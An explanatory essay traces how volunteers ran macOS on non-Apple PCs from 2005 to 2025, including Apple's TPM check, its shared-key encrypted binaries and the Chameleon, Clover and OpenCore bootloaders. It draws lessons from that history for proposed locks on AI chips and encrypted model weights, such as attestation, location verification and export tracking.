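# Tying software to hardware: what macOS on non-Apple computers implies for AI chips and model weights

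## What it means to tie software to hardware

macOS is the operating system of Apple's Mac computers, and Apple allows it to run only on machines that Apple makes. Volunteers have run it on other machines since 2005. A computer of that sort, one that runs macOS though Apple did not make it, goes by the name of Hackintosh. According to OS/2 Museum's *How Apple Created Hackintosh, Part I*, a history of the subject, the first ones appeared no later than August 2005, months before Apple sold a Mac with an Intel processor. Twenty years on, AppleInsider's *Hackintosh enjoying its last hurrah now supporting macOS Tahoe* described people running macOS 26, then the newest version, on computers that Apple had never approved.

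Apple's restriction is an example of a hardware lock, which is any measure that makes software run only on hardware its maker has authorised, or makes a chip work only if its maker has authorised it. Policymakers and researchers now propose such locks for the chips that train and run AI models and for the models themselves. The idea has reached the US Congress, where leaders have agreed to add a requirement for tracking exported AI chips to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Apple had a strong commercial reason to keep macOS on its own machines, yet hobbyists got round its lock for two decades, which raises the question of whether a lock on AI chips or models would hold.

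A good deal turns on who has the machine, and on what one means by "hold".

### The parts that a lock works with

A computer starts in stages, and a lock can be placed at any of them. The first stage is firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that starts it and controls its parts, such as the program that switches on a PC's keyboard and disk before Windows appears. NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions of *firmware* in its glossary. Some place it in read-only memory and one in flash memory, which a manufacturer can usually update after the sale. The difference matters for AI chips. Changes to firmware or drivers alone might be enough for some controls, with no new chip design, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report that grew out of a workshop of security, machine-learning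 and policy researchers.

The firmware starts the bootloader, the program that loads an operating system. On a PC with both Windows and Linux, the bootloader lets the user choose between them. The bootloader then starts the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, devices and other programs. When a browser saves a file, for example, the kernel writes it to disk.

Locks also rely on cryptography. An encryption key is a secret number that scrambles data and, in the simplest systems, unscrambles it. A thief who takes a laptop with an encrypted disk cannot read the disk without the key. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a short code from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the code came from that private key and that nobody has altered the message since. Many PCs have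 a feature called Secure Boot, which stops the machine from starting if its firmware does not carry an authentic signature.

Unlike encryption, a signature does not hide a program's contents. A customer can read and change a signed program, and the signature stops the changed copy from running only if something on the machine still checks signatures.

Attestation builds on signatures. A chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, which others can verify. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a bank whose server might refuse to deal with a machine that it does not know to be in a good state. It also describes a machine with three layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, which in practice means taking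 a digital fingerprint of it, and the bootloader does the same to the kernel. The machine then sends out evidence containing claims about the bootloader and the kernel, and a verifier elsewhere compares them with the values it expects. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to rely on someone's assurance about it, typically the manufacturer's.

Attestation gives a remote party information about a machine but does not by itself stop the machine from doing anything. To enforce a restriction, that party needs something to withhold, such as a decryption key or approval of a bank transaction.

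The two things to protect are AI chips and model weights. An AI chip, or accelerator, is built for the arithmetic of AI models; Nvidia's H100 is an example. O'Gara and colleagues write that some leading AI systems use more than 100,000 such chips, yet high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and with ordinary code they are enough to run a model. Someone who downloads an openly released chatbot to a home computer is mostly downloading a file of weights. That file can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, while a chip can be in only one place. Encrypting weights for particular chips is an attempt to make copies of the file unusable without those chips.

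### Checks and dependences

People use "lock" to mean two different obstacles, hardware checks and hardware dependences. In a hardware check, software or firmware tests whether the machine is authorised and stops if it is not. A hardware dependence is a need for components that only the authorised machine has, whether or not anything checks for them. An attacker can remove a check or give it a false answer, but removing every check leaves any dependence in place. To overcome a dependence, the attacker has to replace the missing component with something that does the same work.

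Apple's first Intel version of macOS had both kinds of obstacle, so the two can be compared on one product at one time. Soon after June 2005, Apple supplied developers with a test computer for $999. OS/2 Museum estimates that it was 99% a standard PC, but its software would not run on standard PCs. OS/2 Museum's *How Apple Created Hackintosh, Part II* gives three reasons. The software needed a set of processor instructions called SSE3, which only some PCs built in 2004 or later had. It could use only a narrow range of disk controllers, and it checked for a particular security chip on Apple's circuit board.

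The check caused most of the uproar but was the easiest of the three obstacles to defeat. The final bypass changed about five instructions. The missing processor instructions took the most work, because volunteers had to write an emulator that carried out SSE3 instructions using older ones, and build it into the kernel. For the disk controllers, they could borrow drivers from Darwin, the core of the operating system, which Apple published. On a PC with the right processor and disk controller, removing the check was the only change needed.

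This ranking of effort is one site's judgement, made long afterwards. But Loeb (2005), in *TPM Hacks of Mac OS X for Intel Beta Prove Little*, also treated the check as a minor obstacle that August, writing that getting past it basically meant making the system ignore the security chip. That worked because the system did not need the chip for anything else.

A dependence on hardware can also weaken without anyone attacking it, if the authorised component stops being scarce. Within some years nearly every new PC processor had SSE3, which removed the obstacle that had taken the volunteers the most work. Apple now designs its own processors, and Ars Technica's *macOS 27 requires Apple Silicon* (2026) reported that the latest version runs only on them. AppleInsider's *OpenCore and Hackintosh are sadly dead after Apple ends Intel Mac support* suggested one workaround, emulating the Apple version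 on a PC, but called it only vaguely plausible. It would require imitating a whole processor, whereas the lack of SSE3 had required imitating only a few instructions.

Cryptography blurs the line between a lock and a dependence. Suppose a vendor encrypts part of a program and puts the key only inside authorised machines. Removing a check doesn't make the encrypted part readable, so the lock behaves like a dependence. But the missing component is the key, a number that anyone can copy once it has leaked. O'Gara and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for location verification, which means confirming where an exported AI chip is. In the version they discuss, a server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its own private key, and the delay gives an estimate of the distance between them. An owner who could read that key could load it onto a second chip elsewhere, which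 could then answer challenges meant for the first. The strength of such a lock depends on how hard it is to extract the key from the chip and on whether every machine holds the same key.

### Who holds what

Three arrangements recur in the debate over AI hardware and its precedents. They differ in what the person with the machine already has and what the other party can withhold.

| | A vendor's program on a customer's machine (macOS) | A chip that restricts its own owner (AI chip controls) | Encrypted weights that open only on approved chips |
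|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the machine | The customer | The chip's owner, lawful or not | A data-centre operator, a customer or a thief |
| What that person already has | The complete program and full control of the computer | The chip, its power supply, its network connection and the building | The encrypted file, and perhaps an approved chip |
| What the other side keeps | Copyright and the supply of new versions | The chip's design, the private signing keys and any power to renew permissions | The readable weights and the key, or the service that releases it |
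| What a bypass yields | macOS on hardware of the customer's choice | Computing that nobody has authorised or can see | A readable copy that runs on any suitable chip |

Apple delivered all of macOS to the customer and had no further role in running it. The check for Apple hardware and the code that acted on its result were both on a disk the customer could edit. A bypass was also software, so a few skilled people could write it once and everyone else could copy it.

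O'Gara and colleagues note that most earlier work on chip security protected users' secrets from outsiders, but when a chip restricts its owner, the users themselves could be the attackers, with physical access to the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly warns that untrusted actors may control the chip's physical and digital surroundings. It suggests protecting the physical surroundings with measures including tamper-evident security cameras, which are designed to show an inspector signs of interference rather than to prevent it.

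Restrictions vary in strictness. A chip with location verification may keep working anywhere and only report its location. An operating licence is stricter, because the chip stops or slows down without a signed permission that expires. The Chip Security Act, the tracking measure now before Congress, is one of the milder restrictions, since CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a passage from the bill stating that it does not require a kill switch.

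Birkholz and colleagues describe the basic sequence for the third arrangement, in which a manufacturer wants to keep attackers, "potentially the customer themselves", from seeing the details of a model on a device that the customer has bought. A protected part of the device sends its attestation to the manufacturer's service. If the evidence is satisfactory, the service releases either the model or a key that decrypts a copy already on the device. Running the model inside that protected part, so that the machine's owner cannot read its data, is called confidential computing. The weights still have to exist in readable form somewhere while the chip calculates with them, and an attacker who extracts them even once has an ordinary file that is permanently free of the lock. Breaking the lock on a chip, by contrast, frees only that chip, at least where the method does not spread as software.

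The attackers also differ. O'Gara and colleagues describe three settings, in which attackers who spend more also care less about being caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial sums but still do not want to be caught. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend very heavily and do not care who knows. The people who built Hackintoshes fit none of these well, because they had small budgets but published their results. A tamper-evident seal would not have deterred them. It can deter a company that could lose its licence, but it may not deter a government that has already decided to break an agreement.

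### Four senses of "survives"

Whether Apple's lock on Intel machines succeeded depends on the definition of success. A lock could count as successful if no bypass exists, if bypass stays rare, if it prevents commercial use, or if it delays bypass long enough to matter.

In the strictest sense, tying software to hardware means that no bypass exists. The macOS lock failed by this standard about two months after Apple announced the move to Intel, since one working Hackintosh was enough to show that a bypass existed. No observation can prove that a lock has no bypass. This is a problem for AI chips because a covert attacker who succeeds has every reason to keep quiet, so a lock with no known bypass may already have been bypassed.

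A way to bypass a hardware lock can exist and still be rarely used. OS/2 Museum rudely describes the Hackintosh community as "people whose time is worth very little". The software was free to copy, but running it took hours of work and produced an untested, unsupported computer, so many people would rather not do it. How rare bypass needs to be depends on what the lock protects. A few hundred unlocked accelerators are far fewer than the tens of thousands that leading developers use to train a model, but even one readable copy of a model's weights is too many.

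A lock prevents commercial use if no business can openly sell products that depend on bypassing it, even if hobbyists still bypass it at home. OS/2 Museum suggests that Apple had roughly this aim, and that it never meant the lock to be very secure, only to do enough that users would have "no legally valid excuses" for breaking it. Such a lock relies on the courts for enforcement, and the technical measure helps show that whoever broke it did so knowingly. It therefore does little to stop anyone the courts cannot reach.

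The usefulness of a delay has to be measured against some period. Apple's check was broken before the first Intel Macs went on sale, so by that measure it achieved nothing. For AI chips, a bill in Congress offers a rough figure. The AI Overwatch Act, a companion to the Chip Security Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal, so its supporters evidently think a delay of a year and a half is worth having. A chip lock that held for that long and then failed completely would have been about as useful for the chips it covered. For encrypted weights, the period ends when somebody openly releases an equally capable model, because there is then little left to steal.

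## How Apple tied macOS to its own computers

Apple had little need to lock Mac OS X, as it then called macOS, to its own computers for the first few years. Macs used PowerPC processors, PCs used Intel's or compatible ones, and a program built for one kind would not run on the other. On 6 June 2005 Apple (2005) announced that it would start selling Macs with Intel processors within a year and convert the whole range by the end of 2007. When reporters asked whether Mac OS X would now run on any PC, Phil Schiller, an Apple vice president, replied that Apple would "not allow" it on anything but a Mac, though it would not stop people from running Windows on a Mac. Apple had a financial reason for treating the two differently, as AppleInsider's *Apple VP says Mac OS X won't run on other PCs* explained. Apple earned most of its revenue from hardware, and most customers would probably buy a cheaper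 PC if it could run Mac OS X.

### The developer machines

Apple had less converting to do than the announcement suggested. Mac OS X descends from NeXTSTEP, the operating system of NeXT, the company Steve Jobs founded after leaving Apple in 1985. By about 1994, NeXTSTEP ran on many ordinary PCs. Apple bought NeXT in 1997 and released a test version of its new system for PCs the next year, but sold the finished product only for PowerPC Macs. According to OS/2 Museum, though, Apple never dropped Intel support from Darwin, the system's open-source core. In April 2005, two months before the announcement, Apple released a version of Darwin that started on ordinary PCs, with a bootloader and its source code. Darwin lacked Apple's desktop and applications, but anyone hoping to put Mac OS X on a PC that summer could already download much of its underlying software from Apple.

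The upper half came with the $999 test computers. Their software had the three obstacles described earlier: it needed SSE3 processor instructions, supported few disk controllers, and checked for a security chip. Michal Necasek, the historian who writes OS/2 Museum, thinks Apple mostly didn't care about hardware it didn't ship, and added the check as a precaution. Apple could require the new SSE3 instructions when makers of other PC systems could not, because the test machine's Pentium 4 had them and no customers owned older Intel Macs. The disk problem came from the chipset, the group of chips that connects a processor to disks and other devices. Apple's drivers covered one family of Intel chipsets, and on most other PCs the system began to load and then waited forever for a disk it could not find.

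Mac OS X checked for Apple hardware using a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard security chip on Apple's circuit board that can create and store keys. The only part of the system that communicated with the chip was Rosetta, a translator that let PowerPC programs run on Intel processors. Someone who used only Intel programs should not have needed Rosetta, but Apple supplied one essential program, which provides fonts to the desktop, only in PowerPC form. Without the chip, Rosetta would not run, so the desktop had no fonts and never appeared, and the computer stopped at a text-only command line. OS/2 Museum suggests that Apple left the font program unconverted on purpose. By the developer release of October 2005, Apple had converted iTunes, which is not needed to start a computer, but not the font program.

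The chip's role became public on 1 August 2005, when Slashdot's *Mac OS X Intel Kernel Uses DRM* reported that several people had discovered it. By the middle of the month, people were circulating a modified copy of Mac OS X that ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside an ordinary one.

Necasek ranks the check as the easiest of the three obstacles, but he also calls it the only "slightly tricky" part of making that August copy. Both remarks can be true because the work depended on the PC's processor. If the processor was new enough, most of the job was combining Apple's release with pieces of Darwin, so only the check took much thought. On an older PC, dealing with the missing instructions was a far bigger job.

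The chip could not stop anything by itself. As Loeb explained that August, a TPM returns answers, and software decides whether to continue. Its makers also designed it to protect a computer from outsiders, not from its owner. Loeb still expected the bypass to run into problems, because future applications might each check for the chip, and volunteers would then have to crack them one by one. That didn't happen, and Apple had stopped using the chip by the time it sold an Intel Mac.

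### The lock in the Macs on sale

The Intel Macs that went on sale in January 2006 had a different lock. Early models still carried the TPM, which confused many people. Amit Singh, a Google engineer who wrote a book on the internals of Mac OS X, found that neither it nor Apple's firmware contained any software to operate the chip. Singh guessed that the chips had come with the circuit boards from Intel, according to eWeek's *Researcher Finds Trusted Computing Chip in Apple Models* (2006). In the same article, Ross Anderson, a professor of security engineering at Cambridge, wondered why Apple would fit a chip it had no plan to use.

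The new lock relied on encryption. Apple encrypted a few system programs before shipping them, including the Finder, which shows files and folders, and the Dock, the bar from which users open programs. Slashdot's *How Encrypted Binaries Work In Mac OS X*, a post about an explanation that Singh had just published, puts the number at eight. A user who cannot decrypt these programs cannot reach the desktop. Apple (2009) quoted an admission of this in its brief against Psystar, a company it sued for selling PCs with Mac OS X installed; the admission was Psystar's own.

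When a user opens a program, the kernel checks its file for a mark that Apple put on encrypted programs. If it finds the mark, it sends the program's contents through a decryption routine, as Singh described in eWeek's *Apple Places Encrypted Binaries in Mac OS X* (2006). The routine depends on "Don't Steal Mac OS X", a kernel extension, which is a module that runs as part of the kernel. The key comes from the System Management Controller, a chip on the Mac's circuit board. In its 2011 Psystar opinion, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, likewise described the extension working with other extensions to find the keys in Apple hardware and unlock the files. The kernel decrypts the program in pieces as it runs, and the copy on the disk stays encrypted.

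An ordinary PC has no such controller and so no key. With a suitable bootloader and drivers, Mac OS X could start on a PC, but only as far as a command line, much as the developer release had done.

This was a better design than the 2005 developer check, since making the software ignore the chip no longer helped. Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, told eWeek that people who wanted Mac OS X on a PC could get around the encryption, "but not easily". Slashdot (2006) users were already discussing a new bypass on 14 February, about a month after the first Intel Macs appeared. The developer check had lasted about two months, but this comparison somewhat understates the strength of the newer lock, because by February the volunteers had been working on bypasses for half a year.

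In January, Apple also changed the firmware from the BIOS that PCs of the time used to a newer kind called EFI, with its own additions. As a result, the finished Mac OS X would not start on the developer machines. Developers who wanted to keep those machines up to date needed a Hackintosh version of the system.

Apple used at least one more layer of protection, which it called "System Integrity Checks" in a filing in the Psystar case (Apple, 2009). These checks help confirm that Mac OS X is running on the hardware it was designed for. Apple said that they were not part of the lock itself and treated the details as trade secrets.

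### One key for every Mac

Apple used a standard cipher, AES, with a 256-bit key, according to Psystar (2009). Trying every possible key of that length is impractical. But Apple had put the same key in every Intel Mac, so an outsider only needed to learn that key and didn't have to break the encryption.

Apple's lawyer explained at a November 2009 hearing that Psystar had removed the kernel extensions that looked for the key in the hardware and added one that already contained it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Reporter's Transcript Of Proceedings*, 2009). The encrypted programs then opened normally on a computer that Apple had not made.

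Apple gave every Mac the same key, probably because of how it sold software. From version 10.5 in 2007, it sold Mac OS X for Intel Macs on a retail disc that was not restricted to any model. Every copy of the disc was the same, so every Mac had to be able to decrypt the same programs. If each Mac had used a different key, Apple would have had to prepare a separate copy for each customer, or make each Mac contact a server during installation to get a version of the key that only it could use. But sharing one key meant that anyone who extracted it from a single Mac had the key for all of them, and once someone published it, nobody else needed to extract it.

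Apple also could not easily have recovered from a leak. It could have put a new key in new Macs, but any version of Mac OS X that supported older Macs would still have had to work with the old key. The outsider would have kept using that version. To block the published key completely, Apple would have had to update the controller in every Mac already sold or stop supporting those machines.

Early Intel Macs contained an unused chip, the TPM, that was better suited to keeping secrets. As Loeb described it, a TPM generates pairs of keys internally and never reveals the private one, even when it uses that key to sign something. The controller chip supplied its key to software, and the computer's owner could run any software. Using the TPM would have avoided the problem of every Mac having the same key, but it would not have made the lock secure, because a genuine Mac has to hold the decrypted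 programs in memory to run them, and an owner could have tried to copy them from there.

Another difficulty, which a Slashdot commenter noticed in October 2006, is that the decrypting extension cannot itself be encrypted, because it has to be readable before anything can be unlocked. Anyone who can read it can study how it gets the key.

Apple's openness about the rest of the system also helped outsiders. It published the source code of the kernel, which recognised and decrypted the encrypted programs, so people could read much of the surrounding machinery instead of reverse-engineering it. Kernel extensions were also an ordinary feature that other companies could use. Psystar's lawyer told the court that, according to Apple's own witnesses, the most common purpose of an extension was to make Mac OS X work with additional hardware. Psystar had an interest in making its product sound normal,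 but replacing one extension with another did use a mechanism that Apple had built and documented for outsiders, whether or not doing so was legal.

Apple shared less of its source code when the Intel Macs came out. It never published the source of its new EFI bootloader or of the component that describes a Mac's hardware to the kernel. Necasek thinks this helped to end OpenDarwin, a project to build a complete system from Apple's published code. It affected the Hackintosh much less, because Apple had already released a bootloader for ordinary PCs with Darwin. The volunteers kept using that bootloader at first and later added ways of dealing with EFI.

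### How strong did Apple mean it to be?

In a single filing, Psystar gave the court two possible explanations for why Apple's lock failed within a month. Either Apple had failed to build an effective tie between its software and its hardware, or it had always meant litigation to be "the real enforcement mechanism". Both explanations helped Psystar, since the first made the lock look ineffective and the second made Apple look abusive, so its opinion is weak evidence. Whether Apple expected the lock to last is still a good question.

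Some evidence suggests that Apple wanted real security and didn't get it. Apple called the lock "highly secure" in its 2009 brief. In its filing on secrecy, it stated that it had never publicly disclosed how the lock worked and that only people inside the company who needed the information had it. Such secrecy would be odd if the lock were meant as a formality, although Singh's explanation had by then been public for three years. Loeb thought in 2005 that Apple might have released the developer version to see what people would do with it and learn what to defend against. If so, the switch to encryption was the improved version. Schneier suspected that Apple instead wanted to make its code harder to study, which would also have required a serious effort.

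Necasek takes the other view. He compares breaking the developer lock to clicking "Agree" on a message in which the user admits to knowingly violating the law, and he sees the encryption that followed in much the same way. On this reading, Apple wanted a barrier that nobody could cross by accident. The name of the extension supports this view, and so does a short poem that Apple hid in the system. A Slashdot user found the poem and posted it, including the line "Please don't steal Mac OS!" The poem does nothing to keep anyone out, and its only likely reader is someone already taking the system apart.

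Apple also had a legal reason to want a lock, even a weak one. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. In August 2005, the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold wondered in *Apple and the TPM* whether Apple would use this law against the volunteers. In the Psystar case, Apple argued that a lock counts as effective under the law if it stops an ordinary consumer, even when its keys are widely available online. It cited an earlier ruling that compared such a lock to a deadbolt, which is still a lock even though burglars can buy skeleton keys.

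These courtroom statements are weak evidence of what Apple's engineers intended, because Apple made them after the lock had failed and its lawyers worded them to fit the statute. Simon Patience, who ran Mac OS X development, testified that Apple installed the encrypted programs specifically to enforce the licence term that requires Apple hardware. His testimony establishes the lock's purpose but not how strong Apple meant it to be, because a much stronger lock would have enforced the same term.

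Apple's later conduct is stronger evidence, and on balance it favours Necasek. Apple dropped the developer check within five months of the check being defeated, but was still using the controller-chip key in late 2017, nearly twelve years after volunteers first got past it. Apple may have thought a stronger lock possible but not worth the trouble, since keys for individual machines would have complicated installation for paying customers, but either way it was content with a lock that determined people could open.

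## How volunteers kept macOS running on other computers

Even after volunteers got past Apple's encrypted programs, an ordinary PC of 2006 could not start Mac OS X without extra software. It had BIOS firmware instead of the Apple version of EFI that the system needed, and often a disk controller or network chip for which Apple had written no driver. Its processor might come from AMD, an Intel rival whose processors Apple never used. Most of these obstacles arose because the system depended on particular hardware, not because it ran checks, and volunteers have spent twenty years writing software to stand in for the missing parts.

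In a comment at OS/2 Museum, Necasek more or less defines a Hackintosh by the extra software it needs. He writes that it needs at least an extra bootloader and, at worst, also altered descriptions of the hardware, makeshift drivers and kernel patches.

### What the added software did

Firmware emulation makes a PC look like a Mac to the operating system. When a Mac starts, its firmware leaves tables in memory. Some list the machine's components and how to control them, and others record the model and serial number. On a Hackintosh, software builds similar tables with the details of a real Mac, usually one that resembles the PC. *OpenCore is Dead and Apple Killed It*, a blog post on how these tools work, describes the result as a hardware profile matching a supported machine.

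macOS accepted the tables because it had no better source for that information. Unlike an attestation, they carried no signature, so a copy worked as well as the original. Volunteers could also supply the key to the encrypted programs, since it was the same in every Mac.

The replacement bootloader connected the PC's firmware to Apple's kernel. It ran on machines Apple had not designed, found macOS on the disk, put the emulated tables in place and loaded the kernel with any extra drivers. The kernel could not block this, because it starts last and cannot reliably check what ran before it. A PC's owner controls those earlier stages, so Apple could not rely on them to measure the bootloader. Apple could hardly have made macOS require such a measurement either, because its own early Intel Macs could not have provided one.

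Volunteers wrote drivers and patched the kernel so that macOS would run on hardware Apple did not support. Drivers were simpler. Apple had built kernel extensions for outsiders to use, so macOS loaded a volunteer's network driver just as it loaded a printer company's software. Changing the kernel itself took more skill. Later 64-bit versions of the system needed a set of processor instructions that AMD's chips lacked for a long time, as a reader pointed out at OS/2 Museum. Necasek agreed, and added that this was again not something Apple worried about. Volunteers wrote kernels that emulated the missing instructions or managed without them. When Leopard, the 2007 version, required a particular kind of timer, they had a tool to remove the requirement within hours of the release. These kernels ran because the volunteers' bootloader started them, and nothing beneath it checked that they came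 from Apple.

### From altered copies to changes in memory

At first, volunteers mostly changed Apple's files on the disk. Some packaged the results as "distros", complete copies of Apple's installation disc with the changes already made, which others could download and install without understanding much about them.

Apple's updates kept undoing this work. Apple released version 10.4.5 on 14 February 2006, the same day that a bypass for 10.4.4 appeared. The volunteer who wrote that bypass took up to two weeks to bypass 10.4.5 too. Version 10.4.6 followed in April. Volunteers had most of it running within two weeks, but not its new kernel, so for months people ran the 10.4.4 kernel with newer versions of the rest of the system. This caused many problems because the newer parts relied on newer kernels.

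Apple's updates could break a Hackintosh even if Apple didn't intend them to. An update installs Apple's original files over those on the disk, including any that volunteers have altered. Until someone altered the new files, Hackintosh owners had to choose between installing the update, which might leave their computer unable to start, and going without Apple's latest fixes.

Volunteers later found ways to run macOS without altering Apple's files. In November 2007 a group led by a Russian developer, Netkas, used code by another volunteer, David Elliott, to make a bootloader emulate EFI. This let Apple's kernel start unmodified on a PC with a suitable Intel processor. By mid-2008 volunteers had adapted Boot-132, a bootloader published by Apple, so that people could install Leopard from a shop-bought disc and take updates directly from Apple. They kept the extra drivers with the bootloader,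 which loaded them at each start.

Three bootloaders, Chameleon, Clover and OpenCore, then dominated in turn, with long overlaps. Chameleon grew out of Elliott's version of Boot-132 and worked on the PCs of its day, most of which still had BIOS firmware. A timeline on the website besthub.dev dates its last release to 17 October 2014. By then new PCs had EFI firmware, but it could not start macOS unaided, partly because it could not read Apple's disk format. Clover could either emulate EFI or use the PC's own and add what was missing. Volunteers began discussing it in 2011, and besthub.dev dates it to 2012. The same timeline dates OpenCore's version 0.0.1 to 4 May 2019. Clover's developers were still maintaining Clover a year later.

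Before handing over to Apple's bootloader, OpenCore adjusts the hardware tables and replaces small pieces of the kernel in the computer's memory. *OpenCore is Dead and Apple Killed It* explains that OpenCore does this without changing the disk volume that holds macOS. The changes are lost when the computer shuts down, so OpenCore makes them again at the next start. It can therefore apply the same changes even after an Apple update replaces every system file.

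Patching macOS in memory works only while the code to be changed stays recognisable. If Apple rewrites that part of the kernel, the patch fails until someone revises it, and if Apple deletes a driver, someone has to find or write a substitute. Still, the method prevented much routine breakage. After Apple sold a copy of macOS, its main remaining control over the user came from new versions. Patching in memory weakened that control because one revised bootloader could serve everybody, and nobody had to prepare a new altered copy of macOS for every update.

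### The costs of keeping up

Graphics cards caused some of the worst problems, because a modern desktop is barely usable without a proper graphics driver, and such drivers are among the hardest to write. Nvidia supplied its own drivers for macOS up to High Sierra (2017). Monterey (2021) then dropped the last Nvidia cards that Apple's own drivers had supported. Owners could stay on an old version of macOS, buy a different card, or hope that a volunteer would find a workaround. In June 2022 two volunteers got Nvidia's abandoned drivers working on newer versions, which *OpenCore Legacy Patcher Retrospective & Next Chapter* (2025) attributes to "some black magic". Its writer, a leader of the project that released the work, had believed those drivers were dead.

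Sonoma, the 2023 version of macOS, also dropped the drivers for the Wi-Fi cards that many Hackintosh builders used. These were a few Broadcom models that Apple had last fitted to Macs in 2012 and 2013, and builders bought them because Messages, FaceTime, AirDrop and Apple's other connected services worked with them without further effort. *Hackintosh In The Pastintosh?* (Smith, 2024) quotes the blogger Aleksandar Vacić, who considered the loss of these drivers a worse blow than the change of processors. Vacić wrote that the available workaround seriously weakened the security of macOS. He thought Apple was probably just clearing out old code, rather than attacking Hackintoshes, because it no longer supported the Macs that had used the cards.

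That explanation fits most of the breakage. A Hackintosh works by resembling a real Mac, with the same internal parts where possible, and this helps only while Apple supports that Mac. Apple could therefore break many Hackintoshes by ending support for its old Macs, at no extra expense and perhaps without considering Hackintoshes.

An invented serial number might satisfy macOS on the PC, but when the owner uses an online service, Apple can compare the number with records on its own servers, which the owner can't change. Hackintosh owners have long complained that Messages and FaceTime did not work on their machines, though Apple has not explained how it decides which machines to accept. The reason is clearer for iPhone Mirroring, which shows a phone's screen on a Mac. On Intel machines, it needs attestation from the T2, a security chip in later Intel Macs, according to *OpenCore is Dead and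 Apple Killed It*. A PC has no T2, and copying the description of a Mac that has one doesn't help, because the description can't produce the chip's signature. The rest of macOS still runs without iPhone Mirroring.

Qualified people were the scarcest resource. According to the same post, only so many of them anywhere will take on such projects unpaid and in their spare time. *OpenCore Legacy Patcher Retrospective & Next Chapter* names thirteen contributors besides the project's two founders and says there were many more, but it repeatedly credits one of them, who uses the name ASentientBot, for the difficult graphics work. When Apple introduced a new way of delivering urgent security fixes, the writer, then a student, spent a whole winter break adapting the project to it. Supporters donated a 5K iMac and a 2013 Mac Pro so that the developers could investigate faults in those models. From 2023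 the project also collected money for equipment, which mattered most to developers in poorer countries.

The work did not necessarily end when a key person left. In 2020 dosdude1, the developer of the leading tool for running new macOS versions on old Macs, stepped back, and tools by several other people soon took its place. Dosdude1 later returned to help with one of them. In June 2025 the writer of the retrospective left for a job with the Apple team that rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, and expected the remaining volunteers to continue. Some problems went unsolved, however. When Apple dropped certain T2 Macs from Sequoia, its 2024 version of macOS, volunteers found that OpenCore could not get the system to communicate properly with the T2 chip, and *OpenCore is Dead and Apple Killed It* reported that they had no leads.

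### Who wanted it

Nobody has a trustworthy figure for the number of Hackintosh users. A Hackintosh identifies itself to software as a Mac, so statistics tend to count it as one. Forum membership and download counts are unreliable too, because one person may download a bootloader ten times and another may try it once and give up. Smith, who used a Hackintosh for years, calls the scene a small but vocal niche, which is probably right but can't be made more precise.

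Price was one attraction. In *The Exit Strategy*, Smith (2025) recalls that anyone willing to spend several hours reading and tinkering could make a Mac out of "some random piece of junk". But Smith's earlier article also mentions people who wanted an expandable desktop for less than $6,000, which Apple did not offer, and says that Smith used a Hackintosh to get away from the MacBook Pro when that laptop had keyboard and heat problems. These people liked macOS but objected to the computers Apple sold with it.

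Some users switched to Apple hardware. A commenter at OS/2 Museum started with the modified copy of Mac OS X that circulated in August 2005, grew tired of hardware incompatibilities and later bought a 2006 Mac Pro. Its firmware could not start the 64-bit version of Mac OS X, so the commenter installed a Hackintosh bootloader on it and used it that way for years.

OpenCore Legacy Patcher packages this trick for owners of older Macs. Apple stops supporting each Mac model after some years, and its installer then blocks new versions of macOS on that model. The patcher uses OpenCore to get around the block. Its users already meet the requirement to own a Mac, so they bypass only Apple's list of supported models. That list is also a hardware check, even though the people it excludes are all Apple customers.

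OpenCore Legacy Patcher came out of the Hackintosh world. According to *OpenCore Legacy Patcher Retrospective & Next Chapter*, its founders began the project in 2020 partly to win an argument online, and wrote the first version on two Hackintoshes, one of them an HP tablet. The retrospective's writer had avoided Apple hardware until then. The first release, on 1 December 2020, let Macs made as early as 2007 run Big Sur, Apple's new system that year, though with many faults. The founders chose OpenCore because it made changes in memory, which let old Macs do things that rival tools could not, such as installing Apple's software updates in the normal way.

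Changes in memory were not enough for very old graphics chips, which needed files that Apple had removed. The patcher had to put these files back on the disk, where the next macOS update would erase them. In 2022 the developers made the patcher install the files automatically and detect when an update had removed them. Hackintosh users had faced the same problem in 2006, but the patcher now did much of the repair work that they had done by hand. By September 2024 the patcher supported its fifth version of macOS, Sequoia, and still supported every model it had supported before.

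Some Hackintosh builders were also Apple customers. Mike Wuerthele of AppleInsider used a Mac Pro for professional work while running a home server on a Hackintosh from 2009 to about 2013. After Apple stopped supporting the Mac Pro, Wuerthele kept it up to date for years with a forerunner of the patcher. One journalist and one commenter are too few to show how common this was, and there is no reliable count of the patcher's users. But the patcher's existence shows that some of the demand for getting round Apple's restrictions came from people who had paid for Apple hardware, sometimes repeatedly. The patcher's developers also produced the workaround that Hackintosh owners used when Sonoma dropped support for the Broadcom Wi-Fi cards.

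### The last Intel version

Apple announced in June 2025 that macOS 26 Tahoe would be the last version for Intel processors. AppleInsider found that Hackintosh users had the first test release running barely a week after it appeared. By November 2025, it reported, they were running the finished system and some of its later updates on PCs, while others used virtual machines. A tool had automated part of the setup, but users often complained of trouble with sound, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi even when macOS was running. The article observed that Apple evidently hadn't done much to lock these users out. Apple had little reason to do so because Intel support was about to end.

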